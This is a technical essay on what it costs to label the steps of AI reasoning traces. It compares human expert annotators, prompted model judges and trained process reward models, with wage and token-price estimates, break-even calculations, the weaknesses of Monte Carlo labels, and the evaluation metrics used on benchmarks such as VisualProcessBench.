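Only about 800,000 of the labels went into training. The researchers discarded labels used for quality control and labels from tasks that labellers could not complete. They collected about 136 labels for every 100 they used, so a budget based only on usable labels would have covered about three quarters of the work.

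Lightman and colleagues call the collection process expensive but do not say how much it cost. At 42 seconds a label, it would have taken about 12,600 hours, or roughly $250,000 at $20 an hour. This is only a guess, since a line of algebra may take less time to check than a step that refers to a diagram. The cost kept them from collecting the data again under different conditions, so in smaller experiments they used their best reward model in place of the labellers.

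Those experiments also suggest a way to save money. Labels were about 2.6 times as useful for training when the researchers mostly chose solutions to label that looked convincing but had wrong answers. Wages would have to fall by more than 60 percent to save as much. The method doesn't suit a test set because the chosen solutions wouldn't be typical of the solver's work.

### What an expert's hour costs

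Labelling for VisualProcessBench cost about $4.60 an hour, assuming eight-hour days. Specialists who work for AI companies earn far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports advertised rates of $170 an hour for experts in condensed matter physics, up to $120 for software engineers and up to $400 for civil rights attorneys. Mercor, a platform that recruits experts for this work, said in late 2025 that it paid experts more than $85 an hour on average, according to Fast Company Middle East.

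The evidence on physicians' pay is thinner. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) lists doctors among the professionals such platforms recruit, sometimes for hundreds of dollars an hour. Pin, a recruiting blog, says that Mercor pays primary care physicians $130 to $170 an hour.

Ten minutes of work costs about $14 at Mercor's average rate and $28 at the physicist's, so $16.67 is a reasonable illustrative figure for an expert label on a whole trace. The client presumably pays more than any of these amounts, because the platform also has to make money. These rates are for AI training work in general, and grading traces may pay more or less.

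Advertised rates vary widely even within one job category. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's daily tally of openings, lists work in law, medicine and finance at $300 an hour on one platform and $24 on another as of December 4, 2026. Some of this gap may reflect different jobs, since the category is broad.

Academic projects can pay much less than either. For *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark of searches that require expert knowledge and involve images, annotators worked on questions in their own academic subject for a base rate of $7 an hour. This was competitive with average teaching assistant pay at their universities. Each question took ten minutes to annotate and four to check, which cost $1.63 at that rate and would cost $23.33 at $100 an hour.

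"Expert" can mean a physics student at $7 an hour or a research physicist at $170. For many university-level problems the student is probably good enough, so a cost comparison that assumes the physicist's rate would greatly overstate the savings from a model judge. The higher rate is right only if the student would miss errors that the physicist would catch. Having both label the same 50 traces before hiring for the rest is a cheap way to check.

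### Why some traces take hours

#### Difficulty

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of difficulty most clearly. The team hired mathematical experts, most with advanced degrees, to mark 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to text-only, olympiad-level problems. The annotators had official solutions for reference, but the work still took more than 500 hours, including three rounds of review.

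These solutions average 9.3 steps, almost the same as the 9.4 in VisualProcessBench, but each took about 2.5 hours to annotate instead of 6.5 minutes. That is 16 minutes per step instead of 42 seconds. Review explains only part of the difference. Even if the first round of marking took just a quarter of the time, it would still have taken 37 minutes per solution. The rest comes from harder mathematics and a stricter standard, since the annotators had to decide whether each step was properly justified as well as true.

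At $100 an hour, the 500 hours would cost $50,000, or $250 per solution and $27 per step. The cost per solution would be about 500 times that of VisualProcessBench, because hourly pay and time per solution would both be more than 20 times higher. Difficult problems require higher-paid people and take them longer, so the possible saving from a model judge rises steeply with difficulty.

#### Review and the number of annotators

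*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of labeling records of AI agents at work, which people check in a similar way to solutions to problems with images. For the TRAIL dataset, one annotator spent an average of 35 minutes on each trace, and then four rounds of verification took 20 minutes each, so verification made up 70 percent of the 115 minutes. At the paper's assumed rate of $20 an hour, labeling a trace costs $38.

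For another dataset, Who&When, three experts spent 84.3 hours on 184 traces. Ma and colleagues report this as 27.5 minutes per annotator and $9.20 for each trace, but these two figures are inconsistent. If 84.3 hours is the total for all three experts, as the paper indicates, then 27.5 minutes is also their combined time, and the $9.20 is right. If each expert had spent 27.5 minutes, the cost would be about $27.50 per trace. Anyone who reuses a published time should check whether it is for one annotator or for all of them.

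The table compares these cases with the same work at $100 an hour. The times include review, but the VisualProcessBench figure excludes the authors' checks.

| Work | Person-minutes per item | Hourly pay | Cost per item | Cost per item at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualProcessBench | 6.5 | $4.63 | $0.50 | $10.89 |
| *MRMR* (questions, not traces) | 14 | $7 | $1.63 | $23.33 |
| Who&When | 27.5 | $20 (assumed) | $9.20 | $45.82 |
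| TRAIL | 115 | $20 (assumed) | $38 | $192 |
| *Hard2Verify* | 150 | not given | not given | $250 |

#### Length

At 42 seconds a step, a person would take about 14.5 minutes to evaluate the average ProJudgeBench solution, which has 20.8 steps. That would cost about $24 at $100 an hour. The longest solution, with 470 steps, would take about five and a half hours.

Some newer models routinely write traces of that length. *TRACES* (2026) reports step counts for several text-only reasoning models, one of which averaged 95 steps on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, 187 on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and 469 on problems from AIME, a high-school competition. At 42 seconds a step and $100 an hour, labeling an average AIME trace would cost more than $540. That estimate is probably too high, because these steps are short and an expert could move quickly through repetitive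 ones. Even at a quarter of the price, few research groups could afford to label a thousand such traces.

The time per trace doesn't depend only on its length, because an expert first has to understand the problem:

minutes per trace = minutes to understand the problem + steps × minutes per step

An expert who marks all five solutions to a problem has to understand the problem only once. Suppose that takes five minutes, and marking each solution takes five more. The five solutions then take 30 minutes of expert time with one expert and 50 minutes with five different experts. The risk is that an expert who misreads the diagram will mislabel all five solutions.

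#### Disagreement

When two annotators disagree, a third person has to decide, and disagreements are more likely in longer traces. If two experts differ on 3 percent of steps, independently from one step to the next, they will disagree somewhere in 24 percent of nine-step traces and 47 percent of 21-step traces. Suppose each expert spends ten minutes on a trace at $100 an hour, and a third expert reviews every disputed trace. The average cost is then about $37 for the shorter traces and $41 for the longer ones, compared with $16.67 for a single opinion. The real difference between short and long traces would be larger, because longer traces take more time to read.

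Most of the added cost comes from hiring the second expert. Having two people label only a sample and one person label the rest is cheaper, but it misses any disagreements outside the sample. How much disagreement to accept, and how it affects the standard used to measure a judge, are separate questions from price.

### Labour that nobody prices

Researchers often call human labels expensive without giving a figure. Ai and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues do this, and so do Chan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who say in *Benchmarking Fine-Grained Error Detection in Multimodal Reasoning* that writing out correct reasoning by hand would be "time-consuming and unscalable". Chan and Zhu's team had GPT-4o write the solutions and then insert errors into them. People only had to confirm with a checklist that the original solution was right and that the inserted error was of the intended type.

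Having annotators confirm errors that GPT-4o inserted probably saved a lot of labour, since confirming a known error is surely quicker than searching for an unknown one. But a judge that catches inserted errors may do worse on errors that solvers make naturally. Without an estimate of the hours saved, it is hard to tell whether the saving justified that risk.

Some studies don't pay for annotation because their authors do it themselves. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), which studies the reasoning of text-based models, used only its authors as annotators. All of them had or were pursuing advanced degrees, and winners of mathematics competitions led the work. They went through several rounds of training and trial annotation, then corrected pre-filled labels. At market rates, this labour would be among the most expensive in this section, so a group that plans to copy the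 method with hired annotators should budget for those rates.

Low pay and unpaid time can also make labels look cheaper than they are. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes an AI trainer who started at $15 an hour, a few cents above the British minimum wage at the time. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on data workers in the United States, covers low wages, waiting for work and unpaid training time. Leaving training unpaid removes it from the cost formula only because the worker bears the cost. Someone who earns $15 an hour but spends one hour in four on unpaid training or waiting averages $11.25 an hour.

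The same report lists time pressure and inadequate training among workers' complaints, and these are a problem for the buyer too. Annotators who have to rush will probably mark more wrong steps as correct, particularly when the error involves a small detail of an image. If researchers then test a judge against those labels, they may count some of its correct judgments as errors.

The $4.63 an hour paid for VisualProcessBench's annotation is well below the American and British figures. The benchmark comes from researchers at Chinese universities and companies, and if the annotators lived in China, local wages are the fairer comparison. AFP reports that Anthropic requires its subcontractors to pay data labellers at least $16 an hour. At that rate, the 39 person-days would have cost $4,992 ($1.74 per solution), still a small sum for a benchmark that other researchers can reuse.

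## What a model judge costs and when it is cheaper

Providers charge for a model judge by the token, which averages about three quarters of an English word. The tokens a judge writes usually cost five times as much as the tokens it reads. One verdict on a trace costs:

cost per verdict = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) × number of runs

The input consists of the instructions, the problem, its images, the trace, and the correct answer if the judge gets one. Providers convert each image into tokens and bill it as input. The output is the list of labels and explanations, plus any reasoning the model does first, even if the provider hides it from the customer. EvoLink, which resells access to models, lists thinking tokens and response tokens together as output. The number of runs is one, unless several verdicts on the same trace are combined by majority vote.

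### List prices in late 2026

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and OpenAI lists GPT-6 Sol at the same rates. A judge that reads 3,000 tokens and writes 4,000 would therefore cost 0.6 cents for input and 4 cents for output, or 4.6 cents per run. That is about a tenth of the 50 cents that a human-labelled solution cost in VisualProcessBench.

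A more cautious buyer might choose a stronger model and take a majority vote over five runs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 and $40 per million tokens. Five runs cost 92 cents, nearly twice as much as the human label.

| Judge | Price per million tokens, input and output | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 and $0.50 | 0.23 cents | 1.2 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol | $2 and $10 | 4.6 cents | 23 cents |
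| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 and $20 | 9.2 cents | 46 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 and $40 | 18.4 cents | 92 cents |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 and $50 | 23 cents | $1.15 |

Every option in the table is cheap compared with an expert, who costs $16.67 a trace. Five runs of GPT-6 Astra cost 7 percent as much as the expert. Whether a judge saves money therefore depends on the choice of model only where human labour is also cheap.

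Most of the bill is for reasoning. The median solution in VisualProcessBench has 193 words, so a judge needs only about 260 tokens to copy out every step. Labels and explanations add some, and the rest of the 4,000 tokens would be reasoning. The amount of reasoning varies with the problem and the settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max. If a higher level tripled the output to 12,000 tokens, a run of Claude Sonnet 5.5 would cost 12.6 cents instead of 4.6.

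A lower price per token can therefore come with a higher bill. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking computing costs, reports that the price per token fell by 20 percent from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2, while the price per finished job at maximum effort roughly doubled. This vendor estimate may not hold for judging traces. Running the judge on 50 traces and reading the token counts off the bill is safer than budgeting from a price list.

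Judging each step in a separate request also raises the cost. If a 20-step trace takes 20 requests, each using 3,000 input and 4,000 output tokens, Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs 92 cents a trace instead of 4.6 cents for a single request of that size. Providers discount input they have recently processed, such as the same image and problem, but input is only 13 percent of this bill. Having the judge reason once and reuse that reasoning for every step would save much more.

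Customers who can wait also get discounts. Anthropic halves both prices for batch requests. For several newer models, OpenAI takes 30 percent off eligible background requests with a two-hour completion window and 40 percent off those with an eight-hour window. Labelling a benchmark is rarely urgent, so these are often the right prices to compare with human labour. Five runs of Claude Fable 5.2 cost nearly twice as much as the human label at full price, but at the batch rate they cost 46 cents, slightly less than the label.

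### The break-even number

A judge needs checking against people before anyone relies on it, and this usually costs far more than the verdicts do. Suppose that two experts each label the same 300 traces, at $16.67 per trace. This fixed cost is $10,000. Afterwards, each trace that Claude Sonnet 5.5 labels in place of one expert saves $16.67 minus 4.6 cents, or $16.62. The number of traces at which the judge pays for its own validation is:

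break-even number = fixed cost ÷ (human cost per trace − model cost per trace) = $10,000 ÷ $16.62 ≈ 602

A project with fewer than about 600 traces would spend less by having one expert label them all. Using five runs of Claude Fable 5.2 as the judge makes each verdict cost 20 times as much, but raises the break-even point to only 635 traces.

The expert's wage hardly changes the break-even number either. At 50 cents a label, double-labelling 300 traces costs $300, each verdict from Claude Sonnet 5.5 saves 45.4 cents, and the break-even number is 661. The wage mostly cancels out because the fixed cost also consists of human labels. If h is the cost of one human label and m is the model's cost per trace, the break-even number is 600 ÷ (1 − m/h), which stays close to 600 as long as m is small compared with h. If m is larger than h, as when five full-price runs of Claude Fable 5.2 replace a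 50-cent label, every verdict adds to the loss and the model never breaks even.

The wage does change the saving beyond that point. For 10,000 traces, experts would cost $166,667, while validation and a judge would cost $10,460. With annotators paid 50 cents a trace, the labels would cost $5,000, while validation and the judge would cost $760, a saving of $4,240. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week on the prompt and the code, at $100 an hour, would add $4,000, which is nearly all of that saving but less than 3% of the saving on expert labels.

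The comparison also depends on how careful the human labelling would be. If two experts would otherwise have labelled every trace, the judge replaces $33.33 of work per trace and breaks even at about 300 traces, the size of the validation sample.

### What else belongs in the sum

Researchers often run the same benchmark on new solvers, which favours the model judge. Suppose ten solvers attempt a 1,000-problem benchmark, one after another. Each solver produces 1,000 new traces, so one expert label per trace costs $16,667 per solver and $166,667 in all. Verdicts from Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost $46 per solver.

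However, a later solver may make mistakes that the original validation of the judge didn't cover, so it is sensible to have an expert label some of its traces too. Labeling fifty traces for each of the nine later solvers would cost $7,500, bringing the judge's total to $17,960. That is still about a ninth of the cost of experts, and more than 97 percent of it would pay for human work.

Changes in model version cost less but are more awkward to handle. When a provider retires the version that served as the judge, new solvers must be scored by a different judge than the old ones were. The human labels are still good, so running a new judge on the 300 validation traces costs only about $14, and judging ten old solvers again costs $460. This works only if someone kept the old traces. If the new judge's errors differ from the old one's, published scores will also change, and other researchers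 will have to stop using the earlier figures.

Ai and colleagues objected to proprietary judges because of cost and reproducibility. The cost objection is hard to defend for a benchmark at late 2026 prices. Verdicts on all 2,400 solutions in ProJudgeBench would cost $110 at 4.6 cents each, or $331 if longer verdicts tripled the price. The reproducibility objection still holds, because customers can't keep a copy of a proprietary model. Other researchers can rerun an open model later, as one team did with VisualPRM, an open judge described below. They got a score of 62.18, compared with 62.0 in the original paper.

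Wrong verdicts cost something too, and this belongs in the sum even though no provider bills for it. Allowing for mistakes by people as well, the judge is cheaper if:

(judge's error rate − human error rate) × cost of a wrong verdict < human cost − model cost

If the judge misjudges 20 percent of traces and an expert misjudges 5 percent, Claude Sonnet 5.5 is cheaper than a $16.67 expert label as long as a wrong verdict costs less than $111. With the same error rates, the limit against a 50-cent label is only $3.03, because the judge saves less on each label. If harder problems widen the gap in error rates from 15 points to 40, the limit for expert labels drops from $111 to about $42. On hard problems, the cost case therefore depends at least as much on that gap as on any list price.

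### Paying once to train a judge

Some uses require far more verdicts than a benchmark does. A developer may have a solver write eight solutions to every problem and keep the best one, or score hundreds of thousands of traces while training a solver. For these uses, researchers train process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They are often small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU), and some can score a whole solution without writing out reasoning.

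VisualPRM, an 8-billion-parameter model trained by Wang and colleagues, scores all the steps of a solution in one pass. Each step's score is the probability the model assigns to a plus sign rather than a minus sign, given the image, the question and the steps so far. Using VisualPRM to choose among eight solutions from InternVL2.5-8B raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 32.8 to 41.2 percent. Using InternVL2.5-8B itself to choose, without training as a judge, gave 33.2 percent, hardly better than picking at random.

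The main obstacle to training such a model is the labels. Instead of paying people roughly $107,000 to label the two million steps in VisualPRM400K, VisualPRM's training set, Wang and colleagues used Monte Carlo labels, which a program can produce without any human verdicts:

1. Take a problem with a known answer, and have a model write a solution.
2. Cut the solution off after a given step, and have a model complete it 16 times.
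3. Divide the number of completions that reach the right answer by 16.
4. Label the step correct if the result is above zero, and incorrect otherwise.

The team sampled four solutions for each question and repeated the procedure for every step. To limit the cost, they merged steps so that no solution had more than 12. The procedure labeled about 10 percent of the steps incorrect.

Two million steps with 16 completions each make 32 million completions. The solutions average 127 words, so if a typical completion is half that long, the completions total about 2.7 billion tokens. At GPT-6 Luna's list price, generating them would cost about $1,350, and 1,000 tokens of input for each would add $3,200. The actual cost depends on the team's own models and hardware, but this estimate suggests it was a small fraction of $107,000. *R-PRM* (2025) says Monte Carlo methods require a lot of computation.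 That is fair in comparison with a model judge, which can label a whole solution in one run, while Monte Carlo labeling takes about 90 completions for a solution of average length (5.6 steps).

### What a Monte Carlo label measures

A Monte Carlo label estimates the chance that a model will reach the right answer from a given step. When that chance is high, the step is often true, but not always.

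In the triangle problem from the first section, the solver falsely claims that triangle ADC is equilateral and concludes that CD is 5. Nearly every completion from that step would also end with 5, which is the right answer, so the false step would get the label "correct". In the circuit problem, step 3 correctly states that the current is the voltage divided by the total resistance, but the solver has already misread the diagram. Completions that keep the misreading reach the wrong answer, so this true step would probably get the label "incorrect".

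The method also makes mistakes by chance. If p is the probability that a single completion succeeds, a step gets the label "incorrect" with probability (1 − p)¹⁶. Some values show how this works out:

| Step | Chance that one completion succeeds | Chance of the label "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| False step that the model sometimes recovers from | 10 percent | 81 percent |
| False step in a four-option question, followed by a guess | 25 percent | 99 percent |
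| True step in a problem that is very hard for the model | 5 percent | 56 percent |

The last row matters most for expert-level problems. A correct step gets the wrong label 44 percent of the time because the model can rarely finish the problem from there. A stronger model would mislabel fewer correct steps because it would finish more often, but it would also recover from more incorrect steps and mislabel those as correct.

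More completions don't solve the problem either. With 64 instead of 16, the false step in the first row would get the label "correct" 99.9 percent of the time. The estimate of eventual success becomes more precise, but it still doesn't measure whether the step itself is correct.

An example in VisualPRM400K shows how arbitrary the labels can be. The question asks for the date in a scanned letter, and the solution opens by announcing that it will follow some steps. This line contains nothing that could be wrong, yet only one of its 16 completions succeeded, which was just enough for the label "correct". If the true success rate is one in 16, the line would be labeled "incorrect" about 36 percent of the time with a new set of 16 completions.

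Requiring more successful completions before labelling a step correct made VisualPRM worse. When Wang and colleagues labelled a step correct only if more than a quarter of its completions succeeded, the model's macro F1 fell from 62.0 to 60.2. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores on correct and incorrect steps, and random guessing scores 50. A stricter threshold catches more incorrect steps, but it also mislabels more correct steps in hard problems.

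They also tried labelling a step by whether it raised the success rate over the previous step. This scored only 55.0, although it seems closer to judging the step itself. The researchers attribute the low score to noise in the labels, which is plausible because the difference between two rough estimates is rougher than either one.

### Monte Carlo, model and human labels compared

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared the three sources of labels on text-only mathematics. They labelled 860,000 solutions by the Monte Carlo method, with eight completions per step, and then had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge the steps of the same solutions. The human labels came from OpenAI's PRM800K. They trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model on the labels from each source.

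They tested the models on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score combines the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds that step with the share of error-free solutions it judges correct. The last column of the table shows a different measure, the average accuracy when each model picks the best of eight solutions.

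| Source of training labels | Solutions | F1, grade-school problems | F1, hardest olympiad set | F1, average of four sets | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The model trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, with less than a third as much training data. Its labels covered only MATH, a collection of competition problems, yet it also did best on the harder olympiad sets. The comparison with human labels is not controlled, because PRM800K, the human-labeled set, contains different solutions from different solvers. The comparison between Monte Carlo and model labels is fairer, since both used the same 860,000 solutions.

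Monte Carlo labels did best on grade-school problems and worst on the hardest ones. On the hardest set, the model trained on them wrongly found an error in 46 percent of the sound solutions. The model trained on a judge's labels did so in 5 percent, though it also missed most real errors. This pattern would be expected if completions often fail after correct steps in hard problems. The labels that require the least human work are therefore least reliable on the problems where experts cost the most.

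The order reverses in the last column, where Monte Carlo labels come first and human labels last. The differences are only about a point, and a majority vote among the eight answers did better than all three models, at 66.2. Zhang and colleagues argue that the test is misleading because it gives full credit for picking a solution with a right answer and faulty reasoning. They checked this on 259 such solutions from the hardest set. A model trained on an older collection of Monte Carlo labels found the error in 1.2 percent of them, while the model trained on human labels found it in 28.2 percent. Monte Carlo labels may therefore be enough for developers who only want more right answers, but they are a poor basis for a judge of reasoning.

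Combining the two automatic methods worked better. The researchers kept a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the model judge agreed on where the error was. About 40 percent of the solutions remained, and a model trained on them did about as well as one trained on the full set with the judge's labels. In a larger run, they filtered three million solutions down to 1.5 million and trained a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the much larger judge used in the filtering, scored 61.2. A small trained judge can therefore outperform the model that labelled its data, at least if a second source removes some of that model's mistakes. However, the developer must pay for both kinds of label and then discard half or more of the solutions.

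### Learning from GPT-4o

For multimodal problems, Ai and colleagues used a model judge without a Monte Carlo check. Their training set, ProJudge-173k, has 173,354 solutions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. For about 26,000 of them, GPT-4o inserted errors into correct solutions, so the location and type of each error were known in advance. The other 147,000 are real attempts by nine solvers, and GPT-4o labelled every step.

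Labeling the roughly 2.8 million steps in those attempts would have cost about $148,000 at VisualProcessBench rates, compared with about $6,800 for a model judge at 4.6 cents a solution. The labels on inserted errors are reliable, but the labels on real attempts depend on GPT-4o's accuracy. The team discarded malformed and contradictory items, but that filter does not catch wrong verdicts that are well-formed and consistent.

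During training, the model alternated at random between judging a solution directly and first solving the problem itself, with the correct answer as a guide, before judging the solution. The reported share of steps labelled correctly rose from 25.6 to 84.5 percent for InternVL2.5-8B and from 11.5 to 81.3 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

These figures overstate how much the models learned about judging. Labelling every step "correct" would score about 78 percent, so a model that scores 25.6 percent is probably failing to return usable verdicts. Much of the gain may come from learning to answer in the required format. The trained InternVL2.5-8B scores only about 6 points above that 78 percent baseline.

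Solving the problem first contributed little to the overall gain. Ordinary training on the same data raised InternVL2.5-8B to 83.4 percent, and the two-task method added 1.1 points. The method helped more on competition problems from a source outside the training data, adding 3.4 points for InternVL2.5-8B and 4.8 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only 0.6 for the smallest model.

None of the trained models scored higher than GPT-4o (85.1 percent). Still, a developer satisfied with GPT-4o's verdicts could get nearly the same accuracy from a model small enough to run privately, with no charge per token and no risk that a provider would retire it.

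### Fewer labels and more reasoning

Chen, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *VRPRM*, trained a judge that reasons about the whole solution before it labels the steps. They started from Wang and colleagues' Monte Carlo scores, and counted a step as incorrect if at most an eighth of its completions succeeded and as correct if at least three quarters did. They excluded the steps in between from the training signal.

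Kimi-K2.6, a larger model, then labelled the steps in each solution. If its labels matched the clear Monte Carlo labels, a shortened version of its reasoning became training material. This succeeded within three attempts for 83 percent of the solutions with no incorrect steps, but for only 47 percent of those with at least one. Some attempts failed because of formatting, but that should affect both groups. The gap suggests that a capable judge would have accepted many of the steps labelled "incorrect", or that Kimi-K2.6 missed many real errors.

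This first stage used only 5,592 step labels and reached a macro F1 of 66.8 on VisualProcessBench. In the second stage, the model wrote 16 evaluations of each solution, and training reinforced those that best matched the Monte Carlo labels. This raised the score to 69.2, compared with 62.2 for VisualPRM. When the researchers instead continued ordinary training on the same second-stage data, the score fell to 61.2, so the training method mattered more than the additional labels.

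The second stage used 40,000 solutions with 165,001 step labels, so the two stages together used about a twelfth as many labels as VisualPRM. The actual saving is smaller because all of these labels came from the existing stock of two million, and picking out the clear cases requires scoring the unclear ones too. Chen and colleagues also started from a newer model than VisualPRM did, which they acknowledge prevents a controlled comparison.

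The small first stage weakens the case for automatic labels. At VisualProcessBench rates, people could label 5,592 steps for about $300. At $100 an hour and the same pace, experts could do it for about $6,500. A developer who needs only a few thousand labels can afford to have people judge each step directly instead of relying on an estimate of eventual success.

#### The price of reasoning first

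Reasoning before judging improves accuracy but takes more computing. Chen and colleagues measured both on the same type of GPU, Nvidia's H200:

| Judge | Output tokens per solution | Seconds per solution | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRPRM, reasoning first | 242 | 2.1 | 69.2 |
| VRPRM, without reasoning | 35 | 0.55 | 65.5 |
| VisualPRM | 10 | 0.41 | 62.2 |

Reasoning makes VRPRM almost four times slower and raises its score by 3.7 points. It writes the reasoning once and then labels each step with one token, instead of reasoning again at every step. More reasoning is not always better, since VRPRM's base model wrote 854 tokens per solution and scored only 42.5.

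If an H200 costs $4 an hour to rent, 2.1 seconds cost about a quarter of a cent, which is about 4.4 cents less per verdict than Claude Sonnet 5.5. If labels, GPU time and engineering for a trained judge cost $10,000, on top of the validation that any judge needs, the trained judge would break even after roughly 229,000 verdicts.

Judging ten solvers on a benchmark of 1,000 problems takes 10,000 verdicts, which is too few to recover the cost. Training a solver can require enough verdicts to recover it. The second stage of VRPRM's training generated 307,200 outputs, and a judge that scored every output in a run of that size would break even before the run ended.

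This calculation depends on which model the trained judge replaces. At GPT-6 Luna's list price, a verdict with 4,000 tokens of output also costs about a quarter of a cent. If a general model at that price judges well enough, training a judge saves nothing per verdict, and the remaining reasons to train one are better accuracy and a judge that stays available.

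## How to measure whether a judge finds the wrong steps

To test a model judge, researchers run it on traces that people have already labelled and compare the two sets of labels. The result depends heavily on how they count the agreements. VisualProcessBench, the test set that Wang and colleagues paid graduates to label, contains 16,585 correct steps, 7,691 incorrect steps and 2,674 neutral ones. Scoring leaves out the neutral steps. A judge that labels all 24,276 remaining steps "correct" agrees with the annotators 68.3 percent of the time without finding any errors.

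### The measures

Four simple measures describe a judge's verdicts:

- Accuracy: the share of all steps that the judge labels as the annotators did.
- Sensitivity: the share of wrong steps that it flags. Many papers call this recall.
- Specificity: the share of correct steps that it passes.
- Precision: the share of its flags that fall on wrong steps.

An F1 score combines precision and recall for one kind of step, and macro F1 averages the scores for the two kinds:

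F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

macro F1 = (F1 on correct steps + F1 on incorrect steps) ÷ 2

The judge that labels every step correct has an F1 of 81.2 on correct steps, because it accepts all of them and 68.3 percent of the steps it accepts are correct. Its F1 on incorrect steps is 0, so its macro F1 is only 40.6. Wang and colleagues list a macro F1 of 50.0 for random guessing, which a judge would get by labelling a random 31.7 percent of the steps incorrect, matching the true share of incorrect steps. Tossing a coin for each step would give 48.3.

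Macro F1 shows when a judge never flags anything, but it hides other differences between judges. The last three judges in this table are invented, and the figures are percentages based on VisualProcessBench's counts.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | F1, correct steps | F1, incorrect steps | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "correct" | 0 | 100 | 68.3 | 81.2 | 0 | 40.6 |
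| Lenient | 33 | 95 | 75.5 | 84.1 | 46.3 | 65.2 |
| Middling | 50 | 80 | 70.5 | 78.7 | 51.8 | 65.3 |
| Strict | 80 | 60 | 66.3 | 70.9 | 60.1 | 65.5 |

The three invented judges have nearly the same macro F1 but suit different jobs. The lenient judge misses two thirds of the errors. The strict one catches most of them but also flags 40 percent of the correct steps, so its accuracy is below that of the judge that passes everything. The strict judge is probably the most useful of the three if an expert will recheck every flag. Without that check, it would badly lower the scores of correct solutions. If a paper reports only macro F1, readers can't tell which kind of judge was tested.

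A trained judge that gives each step a probability can be any of the three, depending on the cut-off below which a step counts as wrong. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes trying a range of cut-offs for each trained judge and keeping the one with the highest F1 on validation data. A prompted judge that answers only "correct" or "incorrect" has no cut-off to tune, which gives trained judges an advantage in comparisons.

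The names of the measures can also mislead. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports a "micro-F1" of 62.2 on VisualProcessBench for its trained judge. When each step gets one of two labels, standard micro-F1 equals accuracy, and an accuracy of 62.2% is lower than a judge would get by marking every step correct. The figure is more likely an F1 score computed on the pooled steps from all five sources. Either way, it isn't comparable with the macro F1 scores in other papers.

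#### Strict accuracy

Strict accuracy counts a trace as judged correctly only if the judge flags every wrong step and no correct ones. This is the right measure for someone who wants to rely on all the labels without checking them, but it is very demanding. A judge that is right on 90 percent of steps, with independent errors, gets every step right in 39 percent of nine-step traces and 12 percent of 20-step traces. The middling judge in the table would get a trace with six correct and three wrong steps entirely right about 3 percent of the time.

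A judge can therefore label single steps fairly well and still have low strict accuracy. Strict accuracy also falls as traces get longer, so scores from sets with different trace lengths aren't comparable.

### Early scores on VisualProcessBench

When Wang and colleagues tested general models on their benchmark in early 2025, GPT-4o had a macro F1 of 60.3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash 62.3. One open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored about the same, at 60.5. The other open models scored between 44.4 and 52.6, about what guessing would give.

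Wang and colleagues found that the open models labelled most steps as correct. InternVL2.5-8B had an F1 of 76.8 on correct steps and 19.2 on wrong ones. If both figures refer to all the steps pooled, they imply that the model caught about 14 percent of the wrong steps and passed about 87 percent of the correct ones. It would have flagged roughly 3,100 steps, of which 33 percent were wrong, compared with 32 percent of all steps. So the model was lenient, and the steps it did flag were hardly more likely to be wrong than steps picked at random.

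Scale alone helped little. InternVL2.5-78B, with about ten times as many parameters, scored 52.6 against 48.0 for the 8B version.

Both proprietary models also scored a few points below their overall scores on solutions to MMMU problems, which cover college-level subjects and are the part of the benchmark closest to expert work. GPT-4o scored 56.3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash 58.5. Only 267 of the benchmark's 2,866 solutions are in this part, so the difference is suggestive at most.

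### ProJudgeBench and its baseline

Ai and colleagues measured plain accuracy on ProJudgeBench, where GPT-4o did best of the models they tested, labelling 85.1 percent of the steps correctly. Much of the difference between that score and the 60.3 on VisualProcessBench may come from the choice of measure.

The obvious comparison is the accuracy of a judge that passes everything, which depends on how many steps are wrong. The paper's figures for this don't fit together on their face. It reports that 21.6 percent of steps are wrong. It also reports that the average solution has 20.8 steps and 6.6 wrong ones, which would make 31.7 percent. It doesn't explain how it computed either figure, and there are two plausible explanations:

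- The 6.6 may be an average over only those solutions that contain an error. About 68 percent of the solutions would then have to contain one, which is believable for hard problems and 2024 solvers. In that case 21.6 percent of all steps are wrong, and always saying "correct" scores 78.4 percent.
- The 21.6 percent may be an average of each solution's own share of wrong steps. A long solution full of errors would then count no more than a short one. In that case 31.7 percent of all steps are wrong, and always saying "correct" scores 68.3 percent.

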